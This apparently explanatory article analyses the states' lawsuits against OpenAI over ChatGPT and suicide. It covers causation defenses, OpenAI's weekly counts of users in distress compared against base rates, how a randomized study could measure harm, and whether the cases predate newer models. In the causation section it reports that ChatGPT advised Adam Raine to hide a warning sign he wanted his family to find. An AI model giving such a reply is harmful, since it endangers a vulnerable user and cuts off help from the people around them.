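OpenAI's most important defense on causation is that many of these users were in crisis before they started using ChatGPT. The company made this argument about Adam Raine and will probably make it about nearly everyone the states name.

The defense is a strong answer to statistical evidence. A high rate of suicide among people who confide in ChatGPT could arise because people who are already desperate are more likely to confide in it. Similarly, people in hospital die at a much higher rate than people at home, mainly because sick people go to hospital.

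The defense that a user was already ill is weaker when the complaint concerns a particular reply from ChatGPT. A hospital that gives a patient the wrong drug can't defend itself by saying that he was already ill. American courts traditionally treated suicide as the victim's own act, which ended anyone else's responsibility, but many now make exceptions when the death was foreseeable. A death is about as foreseeable as it can be when the user has told ChatGPT about his plans.

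OpenAI's software reportedly flagged far more of Adam Raine's messages in his last months than before. A worsening log like this could mean that ChatGPT made him worse, or that his illness worsened by itself and affected what he wrote. ChatGPT's replies are better evidence than the trend, especially the one advising him to hide a warning sign that he wanted his family to find.

The defense that people in crisis were always going to use ChatGPT could weaken OpenAI's position on the deception claim. If it is true, OpenAI needed to make sure ChatGPT was safe for those people before telling parents it was safe.

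OpenAI can also argue that the constitutional right to free speech protects ChatGPT's replies, but that argument would help less against a deception claim, because the right doesn't protect misleading advertising.

### OpenAI's counts of users in distress

In its October 2025 report on sensitive conversations, OpenAI estimated how many of ChatGPT's users show signs of serious distress in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, which gives these numbers of people:

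| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

The two numbers should not be added, because the same person can appear in both. They are also rough, since OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in how it measures them can change the estimates a lot. If its software wrongly flagged one user in a thousand as suicidal, 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be mistakes.

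#### Why these are not counts of people harmed

The counts include everyone who showed the signs, whatever the reason. In a 2023 US government survey, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them had been planning for one week, about 0.03% of adults would have been planning suicide in an average week. If each had been planning for five or six weeks, the weekly share would have been about 0.15%, the same as OpenAI's figure. So OpenAI's estimate is roughly what one might expect if ChatGPT had no effect.

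The figure for psychosis and mania is even less surprising. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia. At that rate, about 2.7 million of 800 million users would have it, nearly five times the number OpenAI reported for psychosis and mania combined.

Neither comparison shows that ChatGPT is harmless. Measuring its effect requires subtracting the number of people who would have been in crisis without it. OpenAI would report 1.2 million people planning suicide if ChatGPT had added 100,000 to the 1.1 million who would have been planning it anyway, but also if it had prevented 100,000 out of 1.3 million from doing so.

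Sam Altman made a calculation with the same limitation in a September 2025 interview with Tucker Carlson. He reasoned that about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week and about a tenth of the world talks to ChatGPT, so perhaps 1,500 of them had been talking to it. The estimate assumes that ChatGPT's users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, so it can't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers that rate.

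Multiplying these counts by OpenAI's test scores also would not show how many suicidal people get a bad reply each week. The updated GPT-5 failed 9% of the company's tests on suicide and self-harm, and 9% of 1.2 million is 108,000, but OpenAI chose those tests because they were hard.

The counts are much better evidence of what OpenAI knew. It has known since October 2025 at the latest that more than a million people a week may be discussing suicide plans with its product. Even a rare failure could therefore affect many people, so OpenAI had good reason to be careful about what it promised.

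#### What would measure harm

Researchers would need to compare users with similar people who didn't use ChatGPT, or who used a safer version, starting before anyone was in crisis. Comparing all users with all nonusers wouldn't be enough, because the two groups differ in age, income and loneliness.

OpenAI is in the best position to do this. Technology companies often release a new version to some users before others, and if they choose those users at random, they can compare the two groups fairly. Suppose 600,000 people at risk keep the old version for a month while another 600,000 get the new one, and 6,000 people (1%) in the first group need emergency care, compared with 5,400 (0.9%) in the second. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 200, so a gap of 600 would be very strong evidence that the old version was more dangerous.

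Even then, nobody could tell which 600 of the 6,000 emergencies the old version caused. It would have multiplied the risk by only 1.11, so the chance that it caused any particular emergency would be 10%. Such a result could be excellent evidence for a state while giving a family almost no help in proving what caused a relative's emergency.

Such a study would also have to link ChatGPT accounts to hospital and death records, because OpenAI sees only messages, and a user who stops writing may have recovered or died. Linking these records raises serious privacy problems, but a country with national health registers, such as Denmark, could probably do it with volunteers.

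### Whether the evidence is out of date

Every incident in the complaints may predate ChatGPT for Teens, according to an Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne. That could weaken the states' case for court orders much more than their case for penalties.

The lack of newer cases is weak evidence that ChatGPT has become safe. The states sued about eight weeks after the August launch. The Raines took four and a half months to sue after their son's death, and Nelson's parents took almost a year. If ChatGPT had contributed to a death in September 2026, the states would probably not have known about it by October 14.

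For adults, February 2026 is a better dividing line than August 2026, because the new protections in August cover only teenagers. In February, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model in most of the best-known cases. Many of the incidents in Florida's separate suit also involve GPT-4o, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. OpenAI can reasonably argue that a judge shouldn't redesign today's ChatGPT because of a model that is no longer in it.

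The claims about children's data are less exposed to this objection, since Arkansas's claim under its new privacy law can only concern recent conduct.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of the teen version give the states mixed support for an order changing how ChatGPT answers people in crisis. The states will need similar tests with adult accounts to justify an order that also covers adults.
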